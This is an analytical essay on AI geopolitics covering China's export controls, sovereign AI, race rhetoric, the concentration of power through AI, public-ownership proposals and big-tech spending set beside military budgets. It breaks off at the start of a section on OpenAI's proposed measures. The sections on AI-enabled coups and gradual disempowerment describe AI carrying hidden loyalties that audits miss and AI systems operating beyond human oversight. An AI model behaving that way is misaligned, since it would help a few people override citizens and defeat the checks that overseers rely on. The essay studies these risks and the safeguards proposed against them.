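Experts disagree about whether China will use AI better than the United States. Specialists consulted for *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the RAND research institute, thought China was unlikely to produce major breakthroughs but might be better at building existing AI into workplaces and weapons. Ding expects the United States to do better because more of its people have software skills. The Chinese government can order a state-owned factory to install AI, but the order does not supply engineers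 who know how to use it. A factory can also meet an uptake target by installing software that its workers rarely use.

Beijing can also direct private companies. Segal describes a decade of "military-civil fusion", a policy of moving commercial technology quickly into the armed forces, and considers the stable relationship between the party and companies one of China's advantages. He adds that the party's interests and the companies' do not always match. Nvidia's chips would have helped Chinese AI developers in 2026, but the government wanted them to buy from Chinese chipmakers. It had enough power over the developers to hold back their Nvidia purchases, which somewhat weakened China's AI capability in the short run.

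On 16 October 2026, the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies and 17 in solar power and biomedicine. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that China would ban the export of core technology from models trained on sensitive national data. The ban would also cover agents that serve national defence, central government business or critical information systems.

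The export controls Beijing is seeking would still let foreigners use Chinese AI through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would apply when a company runs a model containing restricted technology on servers abroad. They would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licences for open-source exports. China could therefore keep its foreign customers while withholding some of the knowledge they would need to replace its products. Customers who use a model through a website also depend more on its supplier than those who have their own copy.

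China's commerce ministry says the revision is routine and not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The ministry also says it wants to prevent misuse, such as AI writing malicious software on its own. These reasons may be sincere, but they are probably not the only ones. AsiaOne reports that by July Chinese officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI whether to restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models. Officials would be unlikely to consider this unless they thought such models gave their holders an advantage.

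### What sovereign AI protects against

Sovereign AI is a state's attempt to control the chips, data centres, data or models that its own use of AI depends on. Segal names the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea as middle powers that hope to gain an advantage in some part of the supply chain. They start far behind the United States, which produced 40 notable models in 2024, compared with 15 from China and three from Europe.

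Governments have backed different parts of the AI supply chain. In August 2025 South Korea picked five teams, including ones from Naver and LG, to compete to build a national model. India subsidises computing for its start-ups and has backed companies that train models in Indian languages. The European Union announced plans for up to five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Japan subsidises Rapidus, which plans to make advanced chips domestically. The Middle East Institute described the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as each investing in a domestic AI industry, partly to get ahead of the other. In 2025 the Emirates also agreed to host a very large data centre campus with American partners.

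Owning a model, owning a data centre and having assured access to someone else's protect a country against different dangers.

| What the country has | If a foreign government cuts off a model | If a foreign government stops chip sales |
|---|---|---|
| Its own model on rented foreign servers | The model still works, if the servers stay available | The country depends on the server owner's spare capacity |
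| Its own data centres running a foreign model | The data centres need another model | Installed chips keep working, but the country can't expand |
| A contract for access to foreign models and servers | Service stops, whatever the company promised | The supplier decides who gets scarce capacity |
| Its own model in its own data centres | Service continues | Installed chips keep working, but the country can't expand |

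A contract with Anthropic would not have helped a European ministry during the company's cutoff in June, because the contract would not have bound the US government. A data centre in Europe would have helped only if the ministry had another model to run there.

A fallback model need not be European. A ministry can download an open-weight model for almost nothing, and neither Washington nor Beijing can switch off the copy. A government that only wants a fallback therefore has little reason to spend billions on training its own. It has more reason if it fears that companies will stop publishing good models, a reasonable fear if Beijing restricts China's best ones. A national model can also be better at the country's languages.

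Data centres with American chips reduce a country's dependence less than their price suggests. The November rule requires new licences for the expansion plans of five countries, including Singapore and Brazil, although the United States has no arms embargo against them. The administration's Action Plan also proposes exploring chips that can verify their own location. Still, a government can keep using its installed chips for years, so a data centre at least gives it time.

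Making something that others need may be better protection. Chipmakers can't easily replace the Netherlands' ASML or South Korea's SK Hynix, so a government that could withhold their products has something to bargain with. But if the Dutch government stopped ASML from supplying TSMC, Europe would soon be short of chips too, and Washington could respond with tariffs. A threat that would hurt both sides if carried out may deter Washington from a sudden cutoff without giving the Dutch much say over ordinary American policy.

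The value of independence depends partly on how fast AI improves. If wide use of AI matters most, a country can do well with a model a year behind the frontier and a secure place to run it. Segal warns that if AI starts to improve itself and still needs huge amounts of energy, computing and money, the middle powers may never catch up. A national model would then keep hospitals and tax offices running, but it would not protect the country against a state with much better AI.

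Britain has recently tried to influence the rules on AI. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always remain in control of the technology. He warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says that Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

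The compact would benefit Britain by shaping how stronger countries behave, not by giving it chips or guaranteeing its access to models. That requires both the United States and China to accept it. In the Action Plan, the Trump administration complains that too many international bodies have favoured burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct. But Washington and Beijing have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, and in September they set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI. Burnham is therefore more likely to get them to agree to oversight and incident reporting than to independent inspection of their laboratories.

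### Whether talk of a race creates one

Critics object that governments help to start a race for dominance by talking about one. If the US government announces that it intends to dominate, China has a reason to spend more, and that spending then seems to confirm American fears. An opinion article from TRT Balkan compares this to the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when the United States sped up its missile programme for fear of falling behind the Soviet Union, which turned out to have far fewer long-range missiles. SETA's *America's AI dominance race* warns that the rivalry could divide the world's technology, which countries might otherwise have developed together. Pavel and colleagues describe a similar danger in a scenario where the US government takes control of AI and other governments start their own programmes because they fear being left behind.

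Defenders of the American strategy can reply that rival programmes would exist even if Washington did not describe the competition as a race. China adopted its plan to lead in AI by 2030 in 2017, five years before the American chip controls and eight years before the Action Plan.

China's programme began before the Action Plan, but American policy may still have enlarged or redirected it. Washington's actions probably mattered more than its words. Beijing steered companies away from Nvidia even when Washington allowed the sales, which makes sense if it expected another ban. Softer language would be unlikely to reassure Beijing unless the controls also changed. The rivalry has not ruled out cooperation. Xi argued for working together on AI just before the Shenzhen summit, as Stan (2026) reports in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*.

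Talk of an AI race also affects the government that engages in it. On 21 May 2026 Trump called off the first signing of his order on frontier models, saying he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts gave the government 90 days with a new model before its release. The version he signed gives it 30. A president who believes a rival is three months behind may see a 90-day test as giving up the whole lead.

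## The view that control of advanced AI could give a few people too much power

Some writers worry that only a few people might control advanced AI, whichever country or company leads, while governments that compete over AI worry about which country will control it. These writers argue that a president or chief executive with capable enough AI might no longer need the soldiers, officials and workers who now carry out orders and can refuse them.

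### The argument from lost cooperation

In August 1991, a group that included the Soviet defence minister and the head of the secret police tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. They had tanks in the centre of Moscow, but the elite troops they were counting on would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

On this view, rulers and owners need many people to work for them, and the chance that those people will refuse limits what anyone at the top can do. If obedient AI could do the work instead, rulers and owners would no longer need those people's consent, and a smaller group could hold more power.

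If a plot needs ten commanders and each independently has an 80 percent chance of joining, all ten will join only about 11 percent of the time. If machines do the work of eight, the chance that the other two both join is 64 percent, and higher if the plotter picks the two most loyal. AI could therefore weaken the check that comes from needing other people's cooperation long before it replaced all of them.

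Refusal often fails even now. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The Chinese authorities imprisoned him, and other officers led the attack. But the historical record probably understates how much refusal matters, because rulers avoid giving orders that they expect their troops to disobey.

Whether AI can replace people depends on the job. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff, and even more informers, to watch 16 million people. AI can already do part of that work, such as reading messages and compiling files. Amodei warns that AI might infer the most private details of every citizen's life from widely available information. Arresting people is harder to automate, and no state has replaced its police or army with machines. The need for people's cooperation will probably shrink first in surveillance and office work.

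For a few people to gain this power, the AI also has to obey orders that people would refuse. An AI trained to reject unlawful orders might be a better check on power than a frightened conscript, whose family can be threatened, but one trained to obey a single person would be no check on that person. Much of the risk therefore depends on who decides what the AI will refuse and whether anyone else can verify it.

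The argument also depends on a few people controlling much better AI, or much more of it, than everyone else. If many groups had equally good AI, each could do more alone but would also face stronger rivals, so power would not necessarily become more concentrated even if rulers needed fewer helpers.

### A small group that seizes power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI more capable than humans could allow a very small group, or even one person, to take over a state, including an established democracy.

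They describe three risk factors. Leaders might staff the armed forces and government agencies with AI that is openly loyal to them, so they no longer have to win over human supporters. Someone who develops AI might give it a secret loyalty that tests fail to detect. Or a few people might keep exclusive access to AI that is far better than everyone else's at strategy, persuasion, cyberattack or weapons research. A head of government is best placed to demand open loyalty, while a company can more easily create a secret loyalty, as in Cotra's argument about double agents.

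The most surprising claim is about established democracies, where coups are rare partly because too many officers and officials would refuse to take part. If that is the main reason, replacing them with AI would remove this protection. But if coups are rare mainly because nearly everyone, including the leaders, accepts that elections decide who governs, few leaders would attempt one even if they had the means. Nobody has attempted a coup with AI in place of officers and officials, so we can't judge from history how much each reason matters.

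A plotter would also have to trust the AI. Someone who used machines to replace everyone who might object would have nobody left to help if the machines disobeyed. That risk might deter a careful plotter, though probably not a reckless one.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to set rules against helping with coups that also bind their own senior staff, and to have their models audited for secret loyalties. They also want developers to share their best AI with several independent bodies, and governments to buy critical systems from more than one supplier. Sharing would address the problem of exclusive access without making the most dangerous models available to everyone. But somebody would have to choose the bodies, and a president who filled them with allies would still gain most of the exclusive access that sharing was meant to prevent.

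### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose power without anyone seizing it. It divides people's influence over states and markets into two kinds. People use explicit influence when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They have implicit influence because governments and firms need their work. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit influence may matter more, although people hardly notice it because no society has ever been without it.

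Their economic example is a cup of coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply it because they are paid to, and the customer can usually afford it because he or she has a job too. By their figures, workers had received about 60 percent of US economic output for over a century. If AI did most of the work, most of that money would stop going to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want.

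One argument is that AI could make states less dependent on their people for taxes, security and law. A government that taxes wages has a reason to educate its people and keep them productive, but it would have less reason if most of its revenue came from AI. Police officers and soldiers come from the population, so a government risks losing their loyalty if it treats the population too badly. Judges and officials use discretion when they apply the law. If AI drafted and interpreted laws, the laws might become so complicated that citizens could not use them without AI.

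Competition would drive these changes even if nobody planned to disempower people. A company that insisted on human decisions could lose customers to a faster rival, and a government that kept people in its military planning might fear a country that did not. Each step could make sense to whoever took it. Services might improve and crime might fall. Citizens would still vote, but the politicians they elected might depend on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law was.

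This account does not easily explain why democracies spend heavily on pensioners. Most pensioners no longer work, and few could serve in an army, but they receive this spending largely because they vote. Explicit influence can therefore survive without economic usefulness, at least for a minority. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs and who expect to retire themselves.

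*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. The assumption matters because workers would keep a good deal of leverage if AI stalled when it could do half of their jobs. Barriers to adoption like those Narayanan and Kapoor describe would also give voters more time to respond. Neither point offers much reassurance if AI keeps improving and voters don't use the extra time.

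Kulveit and colleagues think much of the power might pass to AI systems that work too fast, and on too large a scale, for anyone to oversee, rather than to a few people. The leaders of a state that relied on these systems could stop needing their citizens' support and still not control the state themselves.

### What oil states show

The closest real cases may be rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxing their people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens of these states take less part in politics because the state does not tax them, and that rulers can use the resource income to keep the loyalty of elites and the army. A state that got most of its income from taxes on a few AI companies might be in the same position.

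Research on oil supports one part of this claim fairly well. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013) reviewed the research and found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer and increases some types of corruption. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) found that governments became more democratic as their oil production fell. This makes it harder to argue that the link between oil and dictatorship is a coincidence.

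However, democracies have survived oil wealth. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, point out that the United States and Canada grew rich partly on natural resources and stayed democratic, and that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. They suggest that the resource curse may exist only in certain regions, or only since the price rises of the 1970s. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. If AI works like oil, it should worry people most in countries that are already authoritarian, because other countries would have elections, parties and courts in place before the new revenue arrived.

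Saudi Arabia and Oman have spent oil money on health care, schools and public jobs. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, describes most citizens of both countries and of Venezuela as living in abject poverty because their governments have no reason to look after them. Saudis and Omanis are much better off than that, but they have little say in how their countries are run. A state that got its income from AI might likewise pay everyone a comfortable income and ignore what they wanted.

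Redistribution may not solve this problem. Amodei suggests that taxes on AI companies or capital gains could pay for a universal basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens who once had economic leverage over the government would then depend on it for their income, which would give the government leverage over them. The payments might still be necessary, but recipients would need some way to defend them that did not rely on being economically useful.

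AI profits may also be less secure than oil revenue. An oil field stays valuable with fairly little effort, whereas an AI company must keep spending to stay ahead of its competitors. If AI companies undercut one another's prices, most of the gains could go to users. Unlike oil, however, AI might supply policing as well as revenue, in which case the comparison with oil states would understate the danger.

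### What could still stop a few people

*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) lists checks that people and governments have on companies. People can strike, buy elsewhere, sue or damage a company's reputation, while governments can regulate, tax, break up monopolies and choose suppliers. AI would weaken some of these checks more than others. A strike puts little pressure on a company if AI can do the strikers' work, but lawsuits and antitrust cases do not depend on labour being scarce.

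Companies can also check governments, as Anthropic tried to do when it refused the Pentagon's terms. But the Pentagon made deals with other AI companies. Toh and Mullins write in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (2026) that these deals appear to give the Pentagon more control over how it uses the models. They also think it is unclear whether the Pentagon has found an adequate replacement, so the refusal had some effect.

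A company's refusal is a weaker check on a government than a commander's, because the government needs only one willing supplier. If eight companies each independently had a 50 percent chance of refusing, all eight would refuse only about 0.4 percent of the time. The companies also may not be independent of the state. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes an intimate relationship between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, based on records that The Intercept sued to obtain. Having several suppliers, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend, protects a government against one company's secret loyalties, but also makes it easier to replace one that refuses.

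Courts have stopped presidents, but they depend on the cooperation of officials, which AI might make unnecessary. In 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so, and he gave them back. The court had no troops to enforce its ruling and relied on the president and his officials to obey.

A better protection for now is that software can't do physical work. A ruler who relied on AI would still need robots or people to repair power lines and load lorries, and the people could refuse. In late 1978 striking Iranian oil workers cut off much of the Shah's income, and his government fell within months. Technicians at data centres and power stations might have similar leverage over a state that ran on AI.

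Using that leverage could hurt everyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that if finance, medicine and logistics depend on AI, an organisation may have the legal authority and physical access to switch it off but no workable alternative. Backup systems, staff who still know how to do the work and rehearsed procedures for switching over would make a shutdown less damaging, but a government or company trying to save money is likely to cut these first.

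### Legal limits and company trustees

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei warns that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to reject. To replace that safeguard, he wants autonomous weapons to be subject to courts, legislation and senior human overseers. He suggests giving a court or legal review panel control of an "off switch", training the weapons to respond to legitimate authority, or both. He would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, including by the police.

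American law currently lets government agencies buy personal data from companies and analyse it in bulk, and Amodei wants to end this. He also wants anyone who faces legal or regulatory action to have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. But an agency that could put a thousand copies of a model to work on a case would still have a large advantage over a defendant who could afford only one copy of an equally capable model.

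The off switch is the most direct answer to the concern that AI would let leaders act without other people's cooperation, because someone could again refuse. It would also give whoever controlled it the power to disable an army in the middle of a war. If the president appointed the panel that controlled the switch, it would add little protection. A switch that required the agreement of judges and legislators would be harder for one person or group to take over, but slower to use.

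To check companies, Amodei would let the government block models that pose unacceptable risks in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. These areas do not clearly cover AI that is secretly loyal to its maker. He also wants safeguards against political favouritism, and Anthropic's experience that month suggests why. Masnick (2026), in *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*, writes that venture capitalists who had accused the Biden administration of wanting to shut down powerful AI cheered when the Trump administration restricted two of Anthropic's models.

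In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) thinks Anthropic wants to give the government too little power. He says its draft bill would have regulators block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage. He calls this permission to hurt up to 50 people, which is unfair because a threshold for banning a product does not make smaller harms legal. But the threshold would do little about AI that helped a few people gain power without injuring anyone.

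Amodei also wants AI companies to divide power internally, as Anthropic does with its Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026), the trust's four members elect most of the company's board, and one of them runs a leading national security think tank. The trust may protect Anthropic's mission from shareholders who want more profit, but it gives a great deal of power to four people the public did not choose. It is less clear that the trust protects against the government.

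### Access for everybody

Altman thinks fear of AI could itself concentrate power. In his August interview with the podcaster David Senra, he said that people who want to protect the world from AI may decide to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". SiliconANGLE took the remark as a veiled reference to Amodei. Altman wants society, rather than a few companies, to decide the direction of the technology.

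Altman's own answer is to give everybody access to AI. This would help people who would otherwise go without it, such as small business owners and defendants. But OpenAI's most powerful models are closed, so the company can change the terms on which customers use them. Even if a billion people each had an excellent assistant, one company could still decide what all the assistants refuse to do.

Users of open-weight models don't depend on the developer for continued access, because the developer can't take back a copy that someone has downloaded. OpenAI released two such models in 2025, though neither was its best. The developer can't take back a criminal's copy either, and users can remove the model's safeguards. Wide access can therefore help people carry out attacks as well as resist a government or company.

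Whether wide access to advanced AI is worth the added risk of attacks depends on the kind of attack. Software owners can use the same AI as attackers to find and fix flaws in their software, so wide access may help defenders about as much as attackers. Amodei thinks biological weapons are different because attackers have a strong advantage. One successful attack might also frighten voters into accepting emergency powers, in which case wide access would have concentrated power. Open-weight models would also leave computing power unequally distributed.

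### Public ownership

In October 2026, Ackerman made the case for taking the AI companies away from their owners. His November introduction in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) added that the owners should get no compensation. He calls this "a sovereignty question". He would use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president put national security needs ahead of a company's other customers.

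In an earlier article, Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, Ackerman admitted that the law might not allow outright nationalisation. Congress let the president's power to requisition property under it lapse in 1953, and the Supreme Court's ruling against Truman in the steel case is another obstacle. He suggested that adding friendly judges to the court, or threatening to, might get that ruling overturned. This would take power from a few billionaires by weakening the court and strengthening the presidency, and every later president would inherit both the companies and the weaker court.

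Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, objects that nationalisation would replace thousands of entrepreneurs with a smaller group of regulators, bureaucrats and well-connected companies focused on pleasing politicians. The objection is stronger for AI applications, which many firms build, than for frontier models, which already come from only a few companies. Even so, each of those companies can refuse a president independently, which a single state agency could not do.

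Other proposals would leave the companies in existence. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, paid in shares to a public fund. *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) warns that this would tie the public interest to company profits. The government might regulate AI less if it lost money whenever it regulated strictly, and citizens who received dividends might not object.

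Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argue that if investors lose faith in the two companies, public ownership could align their models with democratic values instead of profit. But Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) calls public ownership "no guarantee of democracy" because elites could keep control of the technology. The article counts workers whose jobs AI threatens among the people with the most at stake.

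The Trump administration has also become interested in owning stakes in companies. Masnick (2026), in *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism*, wrote in July that Trump planned to discuss government stakes with the heads of AI companies, and that OpenAI was reportedly discussing a 5 percent stake. In October Trump announced that taxpayers would receive 40 percent of a submarine shipyard that the defence company Anduril is building. Herbst (2026), in *The Charter*, could not find out whether the stake would come with any say over the yard. He thought the deal might mean the government was taking control of a private company, or that the two were "turning into the same thing".

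If the second reading applied to an AI company, the president and the chief executive would gain from the same decisions and have less reason to refuse each other's requests. A public fund could reduce that risk if an independent board or citizens voted its shares. If the president voted them, a 50 percent stake could give one person control of both the government and the AI it relied on.

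## Whether spending and computing capacity measure power

All of these views treat advanced AI as worth controlling, and the easiest evidence to find for that is how much companies spend on it. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026 on capital expenditure, which covers long-lived assets such as data centres and chips but not wages or running costs. Money is a resource, and the amount spent does not show what the companies, or the countries they belong to, can do with what they buy. Some writers have nonetheless compared these sums with military budgets, which makes the companies look like great powers.

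### The figures for 2026

The four companies spent more than $210 billion between July and September 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Platformonomics, 2026), an earlier instalment of Fitzgerald's series, reports that they spent $155 billion in all of 2023 and about $250 billion in 2024. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) likewise puts the 2026 total at nearly three times the 2024 level.

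| Company | Forecast for 2026 made in January ($ billion) | Forecast for 2026 made in October ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (an estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |

Some changes in these forecasts did not reflect changes in computing capacity. Amazon raised its figure by $20 billion in July because memory chips had become more expensive. Microsoft lowered its forecast from $190 billion in April to $175 billion in July without changing its plans. It had decided to assume that its data centres would last 25 years instead of 15, which under accounting rules moved $15 billion of leases out of capital expenditure. It cut another $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. Anyone who judged the two companies by their forecasts would have thought that Amazon was speeding up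 and Microsoft was slowing down.

In *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, Klein (2026) uses official statistics on what businesses across the US economy spend on computers, telecoms equipment and the shells of data centres. This spending was 2.5 percent of US output in the third quarter of 2026, up from an average of 1.3 percent from 2009 to 2024. The difference, 1.2 percent of output, is a reasonable rough measure of the AI boom in the United States. It leaves out what American companies build abroad, and it does not mean that the economy is 1.2 percent larger, since much of the equipment is imported.

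Oracle and SpaceX also spend heavily. Klein finds that combined capital expenditure by these two and the four companies reached an annual rate of $1 trillion in the third quarter.

### Companies beside armies

Meta plans to spend more in 2026 than any country except the United States, China and Russia spent on its military in 2025 (Hong, 2026, *Meta plans to spend $145 billion this year*). The military figures come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which publishes the standard estimates.

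| Spender | $ billion |
|---|---|
| US military, 2025 | 954 |
| Four companies' capital expenditure, 2026 forecast | 720–740 |
| Chinese military, 2025 | 336 |
| Russian military, 2025 | 190 |
| Meta's capital expenditure, 2026 forecast | 135–145 |
| German military, 2025 | 113 |
| Indian military, 2025 | 92 |

The four companies together plan to spend more than twice as much as the Chinese military and about three-quarters as much as the US military. The armed forces of China, Russia, Germany and India together cost $731 billion, almost exactly what the companies plan to spend.

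Meta's place in the table depends on the year chosen. Its capital expenditure in 2025 was $72 billion, which would put it below India. It overtook Indian and German military spending by doubling its capital expenditure in a single year, and it could fall behind again as quickly.

In OpenAI's paper on international security, Pruet and colleagues think it plausible that private spending on developing and scaling advanced AI now exceeds the military research budgets of nearly every country. Most of these budgets are small. In 2016 the United States spent $78.1 billion on defence research, while all the other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, spent about $11 billion combined. Meta's planned spending for 2026 averages roughly $11 billion a month, though the other members' budgets have grown since 2016.

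Comparing the companies with the United States is harder. The Defense Department had about $140 billion for research, development and testing in 2025. The four companies' total is five times as large, but most of it pays for buildings and machines, many of which serve customers. Pruet and colleagues concede that companies do not usually report the cost of developing AI separately from the cost of running commercial services. If a fifth of the money went into developing better AI, the companies would be spending about as much as the department, but if only a twentieth did, they would be spending about a quarter as much.

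### What a dollar buys

A military budget pays for wages, fuel and repairs as well as weapons, while capital expenditure leaves out wages and most other running costs. Comparing only capital spending would be fairer, and would put Meta even further ahead of Germany. If Germany spent 30 percent of its military budget on equipment and buildings, that would be about $34 billion, a quarter of what Meta plans to invest.

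Armies have been accumulating equipment for decades, while the companies have bought much of theirs recently. Fitzgerald estimates that the four companies have spent just over $2 trillion on capital in their entire history, about a quarter of it since January. The US military spends that total in a little over two years. Its spending also pays for an organisation of people who have trained to use the equipment together.

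Some of the companies' spending has little to do with AI. Amazon's $220 billion includes robots and satellites, as D'Innocenzio (2026) notes in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. Amazon's cloud business accounted for almost nine-tenths of the company's capital expenditure in the second quarter, but it also does work unrelated to AI, such as storing photographs and running payrolls. Even if a tenth of the four companies' total had nothing to do with AI, the rest would still be about twice China's military budget.

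Differences in prices matter more. SIPRI converts each country's spending into dollars at market exchange rates, but a soldier or a shipyard worker costs much less in China than in the United States. If a dollar bought twice as much for the Chinese military as for the American one, China's budget would be worth $672 billion at American prices, nearly as much as the four companies plan to spend. No single exchange rate works for both soldiers and chips, because Chinese companies pay world prices or more for the foreign chips they can get.

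Chips also lose their value much faster than most weapons. A navy that bought no ships for five years would still have most of its fleet, but a company that bought no chips for that long would be left with slow machines. Microsoft said in July that roughly two-thirds of its capital expenditure went on short-lived assets, mainly processors. If a company spent $60 billion on chips that it expected to last five years and $30 billion on buildings that it expected to last 25, and both lost value evenly, then after five years the chips would be worth nothing on paper and the buildings $24 billion. The company would have lost almost three-quarters of its $90 billion investment.

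Most of this cost has yet to reduce the companies' profits. Alphabet's depreciation, the loss of value that accountants charge against profit, was $8.4 billion in the third quarter, 49 percent more than a year before. Its purchases of property and equipment rose 114 percent to $51.4 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Depreciation on those purchases will reduce its profits for years. If the chips last five years, Alphabet will have to replace them all by 2031 to keep its current capacity.

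### Spending on borrowed money

Three of the four companies now have negative free cash flow, meaning that their capital expenditure exceeds the cash their operations generate. Amazon (2026) reported free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion for the twelve months to September, down from $14.8 billion a year earlier, and attributed the change mainly to investment in AI. Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion for the third quarter, and Meta's was minus $2.1 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). Microsoft expects its free cash flow to stay positive in its current financial year. Saxena (2026), in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*, reports that a London equity research firm expects capital expenditure to take nearly all the cash that the largest cloud companies' operations generate this year.

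The companies have to cover the shortfall from savings, lenders or shareholders. Alphabet raised $84.8 billion by issuing shares in June (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). It borrowed another $28.7 billion in the third quarter and bought back none of its own shares. Its latest filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments that stretch past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). If demand for AI weakened, Alphabet might still have to pay for capacity it no longer wanted.

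This does not show that the companies are weak. Governments borrow to fight wars, and a company that can raise $84.8 billion from investors has a resource most governments would envy. Customers are also paying for the new capacity. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year, and Amazon's grew by 39 percent. Part of Alphabet's shortfall may be temporary, because a good deal of cash was tied up in inventory and unpaid customer bills. The analyst Luke Lango, whom Gerut quotes, called it "a 'how do we pay for it' problem". Meta's position looks more worrying. Meta (2026) reported that its costs grew by 68 percent in a year while revenue grew by 26 percent, cutting its operating margin from 40 to 20 percent.

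Investors became much more nervous in the autumn. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 11 percent within hours of its results on 28 October, a loss of over $280 billion in market value. Amazon's fell by 7 percent the next evening. Both companies' cloud revenue was growing fast, but D'Innocenzio reports that worries about the push to build data centres were weighing on the whole AI industry. Slower growth in Google's search business than analysts expected also contributed to Alphabet's fall.

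Alphabet lost more market value in one evening than Russia spends on its military in a year, but it had just as many chips the next morning. Market value is therefore a poor measure of present power, but share prices affect future power because they determine how cheaply a company can raise money. After an 11 percent fall, a company has to sell about 12 percent more shares to raise the same amount. Alphabet is rich enough to tolerate that. A longer slump would do more harm to AI developers that get most of their money from investors, and any company that cut its spending would be left with aging chips.

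Pruet and colleagues warn that a nation that invests heavily in the wrong kind of AI could end up weaker than one that invested more wisely, in AI or in something else. If turning AI into military or economic strength takes much longer than investors expect, a country that buys fewer chips now and better ones later might end up stronger than one that buys heavily now.

### Computing that a government could take over

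Spending figures can also make a state look weaker than it is. No military budget includes Amazon's data centres, but the US government might be able to use them in an emergency. Governments have long treated civilian equipment as a reserve. In 1982, for example, Britain requisitioned the ocean liners Canberra and Queen Elizabeth 2 to carry troops to the Falklands War.

The Trump administration proposes emergency agreements with cloud companies that would make computing a similar reserve. If the Pentagon could use a tenth of what the four companies are buying in 2026, it would have access to equipment worth over $70 billion, about half its annual research budget. It would not have to pay for the equipment in advance, though it would probably have to pay to use it.

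The published totals also leave out some of the computing that a government might call on, such as the capacity covered by Microsoft's reclassified leases. Meta's balance sheet leaves out data centres it is building through partnerships, including one with the investment company BlackRock. Anthropic has told prospective shareholders that it is developing its own data centre infrastructure, as Klein notes, and OpenAI is likely to invest heavily too.

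But a government can't assume that all of this computing is available to it. It can seize only what its police and courts can reach, and some of the companies' data centres are in other countries. Those at home already have customers, so if the Pentagon took over half of a cloud provider's chips, hospitals and banks might lose services they depend on. A commercial data centre might also need new security arrangements, connections to classified networks and staff with clearances before an intelligence agency would trust it, whereas an ocean liner was ready to carry troops after a few days in a dockyard.

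### OpenAI's two proposed measures

Pruet and colleagues suggest measuring AI resources by what a country can get out of its computers, and how soon, rather than by what they cost. They propose two simple measures but do not calculate either for any country.

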